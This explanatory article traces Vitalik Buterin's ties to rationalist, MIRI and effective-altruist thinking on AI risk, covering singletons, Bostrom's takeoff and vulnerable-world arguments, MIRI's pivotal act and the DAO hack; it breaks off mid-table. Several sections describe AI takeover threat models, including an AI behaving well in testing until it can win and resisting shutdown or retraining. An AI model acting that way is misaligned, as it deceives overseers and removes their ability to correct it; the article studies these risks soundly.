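# Vitalik Buterin's engagement with rationalist and effective-altruist thinking on AI risk before 2023, and its part in defensive accelerationism

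## Who Buterin is, who the rationalists are, and what divides them

Vitalik Buterin (born 1994) is a Russian-Canadian programmer best known for founding Ethereum, a network owned by no company that people use to move money and run programs. He is also a long-time reader, funder and critic of the people who first argued at length that artificial intelligence could end humanity. In November 2023 he set out his own answer to that danger and called it d/acc, for defensive accelerationism. He accepts much of what they say about the danger but rejects a remedy that some of them favour, which is to let one careful group get far enough ahead to control what everyone else can do.

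### Buterin and Ethereum

Buterin spent his first six years in Kolomna, Russia, before his parents emigrated to Canada. At 17 he heard about Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, from his father, a computer scientist, and he was soon earning five bitcoin, then worth about $3.50, for each article he wrote about it. According to the wiki biography *Vitalik Buterin*, he co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* in 2011, described Ethereum in a white paper in November 2013, and left the University of Waterloo in 2014 with a $100,000 fellowship from the investor Peter Thiel. Ethereum went live in 2015. He has also traced his distrust of central control, probably half-jokingly, to the online game World of Warcraft. He played it as a teenager until its publisher weakened his character's favourite spell, and he realized "what horrors centralized services can bring".

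A blockchain is a record shared by thousands of computers, so that nobody has to trust one company with the master copy. To send money, a user signs an instruction with a secret key and broadcasts it. The computers check the signature and the balance, and one of them collects valid instructions into a block and sends it to the rest. Each block carries a short code calculated from the contents of the block before. If someone changes an old payment, the code in the next block no longer matches, nor do any of the later codes, and the other computers reject the altered copy. The network also needs a rule for who may add the next block, because a cheat could otherwise outvote everyone with a million fake computers. Bitcoin requires computers that want to add a block to use electricity solving a puzzle, while Ethereum has since 2022 required them to lock up a deposit, which they lose if they break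 certain rules.

Bitcoin's record holds little more than who owns which coins. Buterin wanted a general programming language for it, could not win agreement, and proposed a new network, Ethereum, instead. Anyone can store a program (a "smart contract") on Ethereum, and every computer that checks the chain runs it in the same way. In Conversations with Tyler's *Vitalik Buterin on Cryptoeconomics and Markets in Everything* (2018), he described Ethereum to the economist Tyler Cowen as a "world computer" guaranteed to keep running as written even if a few of the people behind it go bankrupt, get hacked or decide to be evil. One use he advertised from the start was the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a body whose rules and funds sit in code on a blockchain. Roberts (2026), in *Ethereum has long talked a big game*, ranked Ethereum as the second biggest blockchain. But in 2019 Buterin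 told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that "blockchains as they currently exist are in many ways a joke."

Designing such systems is called cryptoeconomics, which combines cryptography with economic incentives so that self-interested participants keep to the rules. Buterin explained to Cowen that its tools are limited. A blockchain designer cannot outlaw bribery as a legislature can, because nobody can define a bribe exactly enough for a computer, and the bribe can be paid elsewhere anyway. The designer also cannot jail anyone. If an anonymous user has put down 70 ether (Ethereum's currency), the worst available punishment is to take it. The designer therefore assumes that participants may be selfish or hostile, and tries to arrange the payments so that honesty is still their best move.

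Buterin also told Cowen that people mean different things by "decentralized". A system is architecturally decentralized if it runs on many machines and survives the failure of some. It is politically decentralized if no single person or small cabal runs it. Amazon's cloud service is architecturally but not politically decentralized, because one company runs all its machines. Buterin's later argument about AI concerns political decentralization.

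### The rationalists and their neighbours

The rationalist community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist. From 2006 he wrote several hundred blog posts on how people reason badly and how they might do better, and in 2009 he founded the forum LessWrong to host the posts and discussion of them. Rationalists try to hold beliefs as probabilities, revise them as evidence comes in, and take a strange conclusion seriously if they cannot find a flaw in the argument for it. The strange conclusion that has occupied them most is that a machine much smarter than people could be a catastrophe unless somebody first works out how to make it safe.

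Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under that name, started out on LessWrong and reached a larger audience through his blogs *Slate Star Codex* and *Astral Codex Ten*. He is more an essayist than an AI theorist, and has written as much about medicine, politics and how to treat opponents as about AI. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, where he disagrees with Alexander at length, Buterin (2026) counted Alexander among his top five heroes "ever since I was a teenager".

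Effective altruism (EA) began separately, in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a society in 2009 whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charities that do the most good. Effective altruists ask how a given sum of money, or a working life, can help most, and they try to answer with evidence and argument rather than sympathy for whoever is nearest. Early answers included bed nets against malaria. The movement later took up the welfare of farm animals and the risk of human extinction, on the reasoning that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. AI has since become the most prominent of the extinction risks. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin in 2019 and 2024, came out of this movement.

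The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is older than LessWrong and EA. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and at first he meant to build a smarter-than-human AI himself. Within a few years he had decided that making such an AI safe was the hard part, and for most of MIRI's history its staff worked on the mathematics of that problem. Lately they have turned to the public, and in November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign, with a film meant for cinemas, telling people that AI companies are exposing them to a risk they never agreed to. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) liked the idea but doubted the execution, because the film never explains why superintelligence would threaten anyone.

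The physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with several others, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, now its chief executive. FLI works on extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It is the most political of these bodies. Its staff lobby in Washington and Brussels, make grants and run public campaigns, including a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in 2026.

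Some of the same people are involved in several of these groups. Tallinn helped found FLI and was an early donor to MIRI. Buterin thanked both him and Nate Soares of MIRI for comments on *My techno-optimism* (2023), the essay that introduced d/acc. Buterin also gave MIRI ether worth about $764,000 in 2017 and FLI a gift valued at $665 million in 2021, according to the figures in *Vitalik Buterin*. Still, it is safer not to treat the groups as one movement with agreed positions. Plenty of effective altruists work on malaria and have no particular view of AI, and some people close to MIRI blame effective altruists for supplying leading AI companies with early money and staff.

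### How an AI takeover might happen

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, possibly causing human extinction. It would not require any person to intend it or any machine to hate people.

The argument starts from how developers train AI systems. They reward behaviour that looks right instead of writing out goals line by line, so a system may pursue something close to what they wanted but not the same. On its own, that is an ordinary defect of the kind engineers find and fix. It becomes dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea from 2008 onwards.

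Suppose an AI system comes out of training with the aim of proving as many theorems as possible. More computers would help it prove more theorems, as would the money and electricity to keep them running. It would prove none if engineers switched it off and fewer if they retrained it to do accounts, so preventing either would also serve its aim. This would be true even though nobody gave it a wish for wealth or survival. Nearly the same things would be useful to a system that aimed to produce weather forecasts.

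Such a system has a conflict with the people who own the computers and can switch it off, even if nobody has noticed. While it is weaker than they are, open resistance would fail, so its best course is to behave well. Good behaviour in testing is therefore poor evidence of what it would do once it could win. If it does win, its makers can no longer correct the original mistake.

The strength of this argument depends mostly on whether training produces agents that plan far ahead in pursuit of one open-ended goal. A system with modest or short-lived aims has much less use for power, and systems sometimes behave well without a hidden motive. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what would be useful to agents that do plan this way, not about how common they will be.

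Buterin puts the worry less technically. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the big question was whether AI is one more invention like the printing press, which angered people and turned out well, or part of a much rarer series in which a more capable species arrives and replaces a weaker one, often unkindly. In 2023 he had put the chance of a terrible outcome, such as extinction, at around 10%. In 2024 he lowered it to 8 or 9%, partly because the previous year's progress had seemed slower to him than people expected. That reason now looks weaker, since by November 2026 he was writing that AI had gone in two years from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

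### The question between them

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is about one in ten. To be certain of preventing it, someone would need the power to find and stop any dangerous AI project anywhere, including well-intentioned ones. They could use that power to stop many other things too. Should one trusted actor hold it, or should power stay spread out, at the risk that someone careless builds an AI that takes over?

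In the 2024 interview, Buterin expressed both fears. An AI outside everyone's control might kill everyone, but he said the "very naive" remedy of creating one organization and giving it all the power would produce a Big Brother from which there is no escape.

There are three main answers:

- A singleton, Bostrom's term, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, takeover by AI included.
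- D/acc would speed up technologies that protect people and that no central authority controls, and so, as the Center for AI Safety summarized it in its newsletter, would not rely on governments taking control of AI.
- Uncritical acceleration, whose supporters call it effective accelerationism or e/acc and, according to the crypto news site Unchained, include the investor Marc Andreessen, would build AI as fast as possible and trust progress to take care of the dangers.

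Not all rationalists support the first of these, and Alexander does not ask for a singleton. He and Buterin fell out in November 2026 over a demand that Alexander calls SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want AI companies that take the danger seriously to stop building, and their employees to quit, even if competitors carry on. Alexander opposes it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would most like a global pause, but thinks it probably will not happen and wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies stay in the race. Buterin thinks that fallback rests on the same argument as the cruder plans for national dominance, that we are the good guys and so must get there first.

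Yet Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger of long standing, disagrees with Alexander as well, and so does Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, which appeared on LessWrong itself. Their complaint is simpler than Buterin's. People who believe a machine might kill everyone should not be helping to build it, however good their intentions. Mowshowitz still grants that Alexander is right about the poor odds of a pause, and calls this his strongest point. Buterin, for his part, claims only "medium confidence" in what he wrote. The disagreement about who may hold power over AI runs through the rationalist community as well as between it and Buterin, and he has been in contact with that community for most of his adult life:

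- 2014: Buterin gives XRP, a cryptocurrency, to MIRI.
- July 2016: He publishes an essay arguing that blockchain designers and AI-safety researchers face a common problem.
- 2017: He gives ether to MIRI.
- May 2021: He gives ether to MIRI and meme coins (cryptocurrencies that trade on a joke) to FLI, and makes the gift to India's Covid relief fund that Fortune (2021) reported.
- 27 November 2023: He publishes *My techno-optimism* and names d/acc.
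- March 2026: He breaks with FLI.
- 28 November 2026: He publishes his reply to Alexander, who answers within days.

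## The case for a singleton in early existential-risk thought

Well before Buterin wrote about AI, some of the people most worried about an AI takeover had come to think that the safest world might be one with a single power at the top, or a singleton. Discussions of their work tend to conflate predicting that such a power will form, hoping that it does, and intending to create it. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form and had mixed feelings about whether that would be good. MIRI described steps by which a careful project might use its AI to end the danger from everyone else's, but did not propose to build such an AI itself.

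### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom used the word "singleton" for years before he settled on a definition. In a November 1998 email, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good one. He explained that a singleton need not have a single mind and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled a future in which colonists race one another across space and burn up its resources on the way. Such a world would be too wasteful to be a singleton.

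Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that a philosophy journal printed the next year, finally gave a definition. Besides being able to prevent threats to its supremacy, from inside or outside, the agency at the top has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. He allowed a singleton a surprising range of forms:

- a democratic world republic;
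- a world dictatorship;
- a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nobody is strong enough to thwart;
- a human mind that someone has copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world;
- a world in which all sufficiently advanced people and cultures have come to share fundamentally the same values;
- a moral code that has spread everywhere because its followers favour one another, so that holdouts do better by joining.

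A singleton might contain many people with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If a machine ran it, the inhabitants might hardly notice, because the machine could limit itself to guaranteeing security and a few other minimal tasks. Bostrom thinks all forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to.

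Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton makes the idea harder to reject than it first appears, but also less informative. Someone who strongly opposes world government might still welcome strong global norms against reckless AI, and Bostrom would count the result as a singleton if those norms reliably enforced themselves. When he wrote in 2005 that Earth-originating life was more likely than not to form a singleton eventually, he meant any outcome that fit this definition and was not specifically predicting that an AI company would seize the planet.

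As evidence for the bet, he cited the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nations to international bodies. He also cited technologies that could make central control easier, including surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI. But he wrote that wider use of cryptography, on which Buterin would build his career, might make it harder for strongly centralized singletons to form.

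### From a fast takeoff to a single power

Nine years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the prediction more specific by describing how one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. His argument starts with the speed of takeoff.

Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as dI/dt = O/R. O is "optimization power", roughly the amount of well-directed effort going into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. At first, nearly all of O comes from human programmers and the wider world. As the system gets better at AI research, it supplies more of O itself, until it reaches the "crossover", where it supplies more than everyone else combined. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all of O, intelligence grows exponentially.

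The system's capability could also grow faster than that. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, human effort alone doubles it every 18 months, because the system gets easier to improve as it gets better. Once the system contributes as much to its own improvement as humans do, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and just under 18 months after that point the system is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom says that nobody yet knew how the difficulty of improving a system changes near the human level. He thought a fast or medium takeoff likelier than a slow one, but could not rule out a slow one.

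The speed of an AI takeoff determines how much a given lead matters. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century and found that the runner-up trailed the leader by between one month (putting a person in space) and 60 months (missiles with several independently aimed warheads). If takeoff takes days or weeks, a project with even a month's lead finishes before the second has started, whereas if it takes decades, many projects go through it at the same time.

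A takeoff lasting a year may or may not give the leading project what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough for complete world domination. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and it is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Both projects are in takeoff at once for part of that time, but the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage because it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

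Bostrom thinks that copying, which normally narrows the gap between a leader and its rivals, works less well when the leader is far ahead. The followers may not be able to use what they learn, and a strong enough leader could stop leaks or sabotage the competition. An AI system would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

A power that has the advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 it instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency in which the great powers had no veto. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could outvote him.

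Bostrom lists what holds people back when they could seize power. Most people and states do not want unlimited resources badly enough to gamble everything for them. They also observe moral limits and doubt that a seizure of power would go as planned. Conspirators have reason to fear one another, because if sixty people in a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Conquest also takes a lot of resources. A superintelligent agent might have none of these inhibitions. It might value resources without limit, foresee the consequences clearly, have no internal factions, and need few resources to win.

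This is the strongest part of the argument if an AI acting for itself holds the advantage. It is weaker if a company or government holds it through an obedient AI, because the people in charge would still have scruples and internal rivals. Only the drop in cost, and perhaps better advice about the consequences, would apply equally to them. Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other at the press of a button without hurting anyone. If it did so to set up a fair and representative world government, he was not sure there would be even "a cogent moral objection".

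He thought the first superintelligence might overpower everyone, including its makers, in which case the singleton and the AI takeover would be the same event. He also thought a slow takeoff could still lead to a singleton. Two projects might become superintelligent a few days apart and then face a second breakthrough at machine speed, in which a lead of a few days could again be decisive. He added that a lead would no longer have this effect if secrets leaked as fast as research advanced.

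### Why a world of many powers looked worse

Bostrom saw reasons to welcome a good singleton in the harm that many independent powers might do to one another and to themselves. These reasons are separate from the prediction that a singleton will form.

Teams developing AI might race each other. In a model Nick Bostrom presents in *Superintelligence*, several teams divide their effort between building AI and making it safe. If all are equally able, the team that puts the least effort into safety wins, so in equilibrium no team puts in any. Differences in ability weaken this result, because a team far ahead can take some precautions and still win. Adding competitors increases the danger, and less obviously, so does letting the teams know how they and their rivals are doing.

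They might also survive the race but later lose what they cared about. Bostrom argues that if digital minds can copy themselves and compete for work, the most productive will prosper, whether or not they are happy, enjoy music or are even conscious. At the extreme, he imagines an economy of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children". Competition would produce this outcome without any tyrant choosing it, because each participant who resisted would lose ground to those who did not.

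Bostrom argued that a patient singleton, alert to the risk of extinction, would need no technology beyond what humanity already has. With no rivals, it could put off dangerous inventions, including machine intelligence, while it improved education and collective decision-making. He considered the desirability of a world of many powers "very doubtful." He even allowed that it might be worth accepting some extra danger from a faster takeoff to get a singleton, if having one were important enough for avoiding later disasters.

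His practical advice was milder than this might suggest. He wanted AI developers to collaborate, ideally with many people having a say in the project's aims. He also proposed a norm that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals, which firms could adopt by promising to share profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year. He saw that early collaboration might prevent a singleton, because nations could build superintelligence together and still refuse to let the joint project govern them.

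### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a broader argument in which AI has only a small part. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks luck explains why nobody has yet drawn a black one.

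His example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. A government could have closed the physics departments, but bored and suspicious graduate students would have worked out why. Eventually anyone could have destroyed a city, and a few of the world's billions of people would have wanted to.

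The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, which is the world's present state, governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing even the most abhorred crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

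A technology can be a black ball even if no madman uses it. It might give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or give millions of ordinary people a reason to do small harms that add up to ruin, as a much worse form of global warming would. An experiment might also go wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Bostrom groups the AI race with the dangers that tempt powerful actors, because a developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

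Bostrom considers the less drastic remedies and finds them inadequate. Halting all technological development would itself be catastrophic. Changing people's motives does little where one person is enough to cause disaster, and he guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut that kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He is more favourable to slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he says this cannot be a complete answer where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where attack keeps the advantage once both are mature. He published this reservation, which anyone relying on defensive technology has to address, four years before Buterin named d/acc.

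The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. To stop individuals who could cause mass destruction, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the feeds and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. The name "freedom tag" reads like satire, but he seriously estimates the cost at about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. When a technology gives states an incentive to go to war, he thinks only effective global governance would be reliable. Under the hypothesis, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would do as well as a world institution.

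Bostrom considers building the surveillance system before the danger appears and leaving it mostly unused. Waiting would avoid building it needlessly, but treaties take decades, and a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. He grants that building it early risks "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to give permission before the system operates, enforced in part by cryptography. This idea is rather like Ethereum, though Bostrom also wonders whether a cryptoeconomic mechanism could itself be a black ball, by letting criminal enterprises grow beyond anything states can now suppress.

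Bostrom endorses less of this than his critics sometimes suppose. When *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenged him, a commenter replied that people often misread him, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only given a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use. The commenter is right that the claim is conditional, but makes the condition too narrow. Bostrom holds that surveillance of everyone would be necessary for any general ability to cope with technologies that let individuals destroy on a mass scale. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, because he sets aside most of the arguments against them as already well known. He therefore shows a real benefit of central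 power without weighing it against the drawbacks that Buterin objects to.

### What MIRI thought the first builder must do

MIRI was more concerned with AI, and with the order in which events would have to happen. MIRI (2016) described optimistic scenarios that began gently, with a research community that forms around the problem, develops formal tools and moves AI researchers towards a minimal consensus on best practice. The following December, MIRI (2017) published a starker account with the fundraiser to which Buterin gave ether. It starts from a good outcome and works backwards through the steps that would most likely have had to come before it. AGI here means artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, and an aligned AGI is one that does what its makers intend.

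1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be, taking all sentient beings into account, and brings it about.
2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to gain the knowledge and judgement to choose well, because anyone who rushes to lock in a favoured future is likely to make catastrophic mistakes.
3. Before the stable period can begin, somebody ends the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe.
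4. To end it, they use some risk-mitigating technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology in time is to have AGI systems carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. Developers therefore build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities that those tasks need, since each further capability is one more thing to align.
7. Two things make this possible. One project has a large enough technical lead to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers understand how their system solves problems internally.
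8. Leading researchers have earlier steered the field towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

MIRI wanted the leading project to have strong security, keep its research closed, put alignment first, and have enough resources, "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. It did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions. It thought the eventual builder could be anything from a small start-up to a large multinational collaboration, and it reserved for itself only the research behind the last item on the list. It also said that some less likely routes to a good outcome deserved some of the world's effort.

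MIRI's post does not use the terms "singleton" or "pivotal act". It also leaves out what the risk-mitigating technology would do, and to whom, which a reader worried about concentrated power would most want to know. MIRI promised more detail soon, but its staff later explained that some of the topics were sensitive and that they had struggled to word them. A donor reading the post in 2017 could tell that MIRI hoped for one careful project with a lead, but not how that project would use its lead.

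Yudkowsky was blunter in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism that he posted on LessWrong in June 2022. He argued that even if one group builds a powerful AI and keeps it safe, perhaps five other groups could build something equally dangerous within a couple of years, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep spreading. One careless group could then kill everyone, and the safe AI would not prevent this unless its makers used it to stop the others. Stopping them would be a pivotal act, meaning one large action, taken while few or no rivals have such an AI, that prevents anyone else from building a lethal one.

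His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He said he did not actually advocate this, and that it slightly overstated the power a pivotal act would need. He chose it because he thought people could not acceptably discuss any of the real candidates. He also denied that there was a gentler version, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop everyone else. The makers would therefore have to align a very powerful system on the first critical attempt, and by then he did not think anyone was close to managing this. In 2017 MIRI had seen a pivotal act as its most likely route to success, but its co-founder later used the idea mostly to explain why he expected failure.

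A pivotal act need not create a ruler. MIRI wanted humanity as a whole to choose its future later, and the power to prevent dangerous AI is narrower than the control over taxes and territory in Bostrom's definition. But people would still know how to build AI after the chips were destroyed. Keeping the danger away through the stable period would require someone or something fairly close to a singleton to stop them from trying again.

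### Doubts within the camp

Bostrom also wrote down much of the case against a singleton. In 2005 he observed that if a state goes bad, competitors may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, people can leave, and the example of better-run societies can encourage reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and good surveillance might let it last for ever, because "all the eggs are in one basket". Trying to create a singleton by force while others still had real power would carry its own dangers. In 2019 he added that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never again permit the experiments that could show people a better way.

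Other writers doubted that one project would get so far ahead. Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog they then shared. He expected AI to improve through many separate innovations that firms would trade and copy, so that no small team would outgrow the rest of the world economy. Bostrom, however, had used Hanson's model of the wasteful space race as an argument for a singleton. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that before anyone had an overwhelmingly powerful AI, others would have slightly weaker ones that were already transforming the economy, so the leader would face rivals with strong AI of their own. Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, proposed in 2019 that superintelligence might take the form of many specialized services rather than a single agent with a plan for the world.

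These disagreements were mostly about what would happen, but Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, objected to the intention to take control. In April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared, he argued on LessWrong that a laboratory planning to force its will on everyone else would lose the trust of outsiders and give its rivals a reason to race. He thought many institutions, including governments, could share the work of shutting down dangerous projects once somebody had shown them the danger. Critch also saw risks in a world of many powers. A year earlier he had described how competing companies run by AI might destroy humanity without any one system taking over.

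## Buterin's 2016 argument that blockchain design and AI safety share a problem

Bostrom and MIRI asked who should hold power over a future AI. Buterin came to a similar question through a failure on his own network, Ethereum. In June 2016 a thief drained a large fund that ran on it. On 4 July, while users were still arguing over whether to take the money back, Buterin published *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (Buterin, 2016), an essay for people who study existential risk. He argued that blockchain designers and AI-safety researchers were working on "fundamentally the same problem". He thanked Jaan Tallinn, the MIRI donor and FLI co-founder, for early comments.

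Buterin argued that AI safety and blockchain design both try to regulate something complex and clever with something "very simple and dumb" that is hard to change once it exists. An AI researcher specifies a goal and a superintelligent machine looks for ways to satisfy it, while a blockchain designer sets rules for payments and thousands of strangers look for ways to profit from them. Buterin described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150.

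Nobody can measure an IQ of 5 or 6000, and Buterin granted that the problems are "certainly different". But in both cases the weaker side has to commit itself first, and the stronger side can then search for whatever the weaker side overlooked. In 2016 AI researchers had no superintelligence to practise on. If the likeness is real, blockchains are useful to them because blockchains fail often, in public, and without killing anyone.

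### What happened to The DAO

He had in mind the failure of The DAO, an investment fund with no managers. People sent it ether in exchange for tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. Members who wanted to leave could "split" from the fund, which moved their share into a smaller copy called a child DAO. DuPont (2017) recounts that its supporters also appointed 12 well-known people as curators, including Buterin, and that their names lent the fund credibility.

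Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, published a warning with two colleagues in May 2016 that nobody should use the DAO. Three weeks later someone exploited one of the flaws. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, compares the bug to a cash machine that checks the balance, hands over the money and only then deducts it. If a customer starts another withdrawal before the deduction, the machine pays out again from the same balance. The attacker did this by repeatedly calling the split function from inside the first call. They took about $60 million, or 5 per cent of all ether, and another 10 per cent was at risk.

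The attacker could not yet spend the stolen ether, which had gone into a child DAO. On the day of the theft, Buterin (2016) told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* that the child DAO's rules would prevent any withdrawal for about 27 days. Sirer had disliked these waiting periods before the attack because they made it hard for ordinary members to get their money out.

No bank or court could simply return the money. Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers calling themselves Robin Hood used the same kind of exploit to move some of it out of reach, but only partly succeeded. Buterin's first plan was a "soft fork", a software change that would have miners, whose computers then added blocks, reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its children. Researchers writing on the blog Hacking Distributed found that attackers could use this change to overload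 the network. That left a "hard fork", which would alter the record of who owned the ether.

Jeffrey Wilcke (2016), who led one of Ethereum's software teams, announced in *To fork or not to fork* that whether to fork was not a decision for the Ethereum Foundation "or any other single entity". Developers lobbied for the fork, holders of ether voted in an informal poll, and each miner chose which software to run. Buterin (2016) reported the result on 20 July in *Hard Fork Completed*. At block 1,920,000 the new software moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which investors could withdraw their share. Roughly 85 per cent of miners followed the fork.

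A minority kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic. They wanted a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference", in the words of its declaration of independence. Sirer puts Ethereum Classic's value today at far less than 1 per cent of Ethereum's. In January 2026 a revived version of The DAO pledged more than 75,000 ether left over from the rescue to Ethereum security, according to Harrison (2026), in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*.

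### Goals, curators, delays and proofs

Buterin wrote the essay in the middle of this crisis, when the stolen money was locked up but the rescue was still uncertain. Much of it lists things each field might borrow from the other.

Buterin argued that blockchain designers could learn from AI researchers why it is so hard to write down what one wants. If someone tells a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, he wrote, it may conclude that killing everyone first is the most reliable method. If they forbid killing, it may freeze everyone instead. He had given a fuller version two weeks earlier in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016), in which the AI gets 99.99 per cent of the way with molecular biology before it notices that human extinction would achieve the rest. He credited the idea to the "friendly AI research community", which calls it complexity of value: people want so many things,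 and understand their own wants so poorly, that any written version leaves something out.

He applied this to The DAO by asking what makes a withdrawal a theft. The attacker used the program exactly as written, so if the code is the whole agreement, the investors made a donation. Calling it theft means appealing to what the investors intended, which was not in the code. A designer could not fix this by adding a rule against anyone taking 10,000 ether, because the members might have approved that payment for a valuable service. A further rule requiring approval would leave open whether someone had manipulated the vote.

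The same difficulty appears when people try to govern by a single measure of success. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle had proposed a "DAO democracy" because, as he argues in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, ordinary voters lack the expertise to govern and experts would govern in their own interest. Buterin did not claim to have a suitable measure for such a system, but he thought it would need to rise with social and technological progress, fall with existential risk, and be simple enough that people would not fight over how to calculate it.

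Buterin also thought AI researchers might be interested in how DAO developers had begun to use curators. The new curators would have enough power to rescue a DAO from an attack, but could do only moderate damage themselves. He saw some similarity to the research that Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford were then doing on interruptible AI. They wanted people to be able to halt a learning system without teaching it to avoid being halted.

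The similarity is looser than it looks, though I think it is more useful for that reason.

The limits on curators protect users from the people who control the off switch, while interruptibility concerns whether the machine can prevent those people from using it. A safe off switch for a powerful AI would need both, and it would only allow people to stop the AI, not direct it.

The rescue was possible only because The DAO's rules made every action slow, which is why Buterin called enforced delay "highly underappreciated". The delay helped because everyone could see the theft in a public record and the thief could do little while the others deliberated. An AI that behaved well until it could win would give no such warning, and it might be able to do a lot in 27 days.

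His other suggestion was formal verification, in which one program proves that another has some stated property. A proof can show that nobody can take a certain action in less than seven days, or for 48 hours after the curators vote to block it. It can't show that a contract is honest, because nobody can state exactly what honesty requires. Buterin thought similar proofs might rule out simple bugs in an AI's reward function that make some unintended behaviour look extremely valuable. He had also noticed that a full list of fairness conditions might be so long that the list itself had a bug.

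### Cooperation between agents that can read each other

The most speculative exchange concerns agents that cooperate because they can inspect each other's code. Buterin had worked out the idea the year before in *Superrationality and DAOs* (Buterin, 2015), which starts from a version of the prisoner's dilemma that he took from Yudkowsky. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. An AI from another universe cares only about making paperclips and wants the same substance to make them. Each side can cooperate or "defect" by grabbing extra for itself, which destroys some of the supply.

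| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
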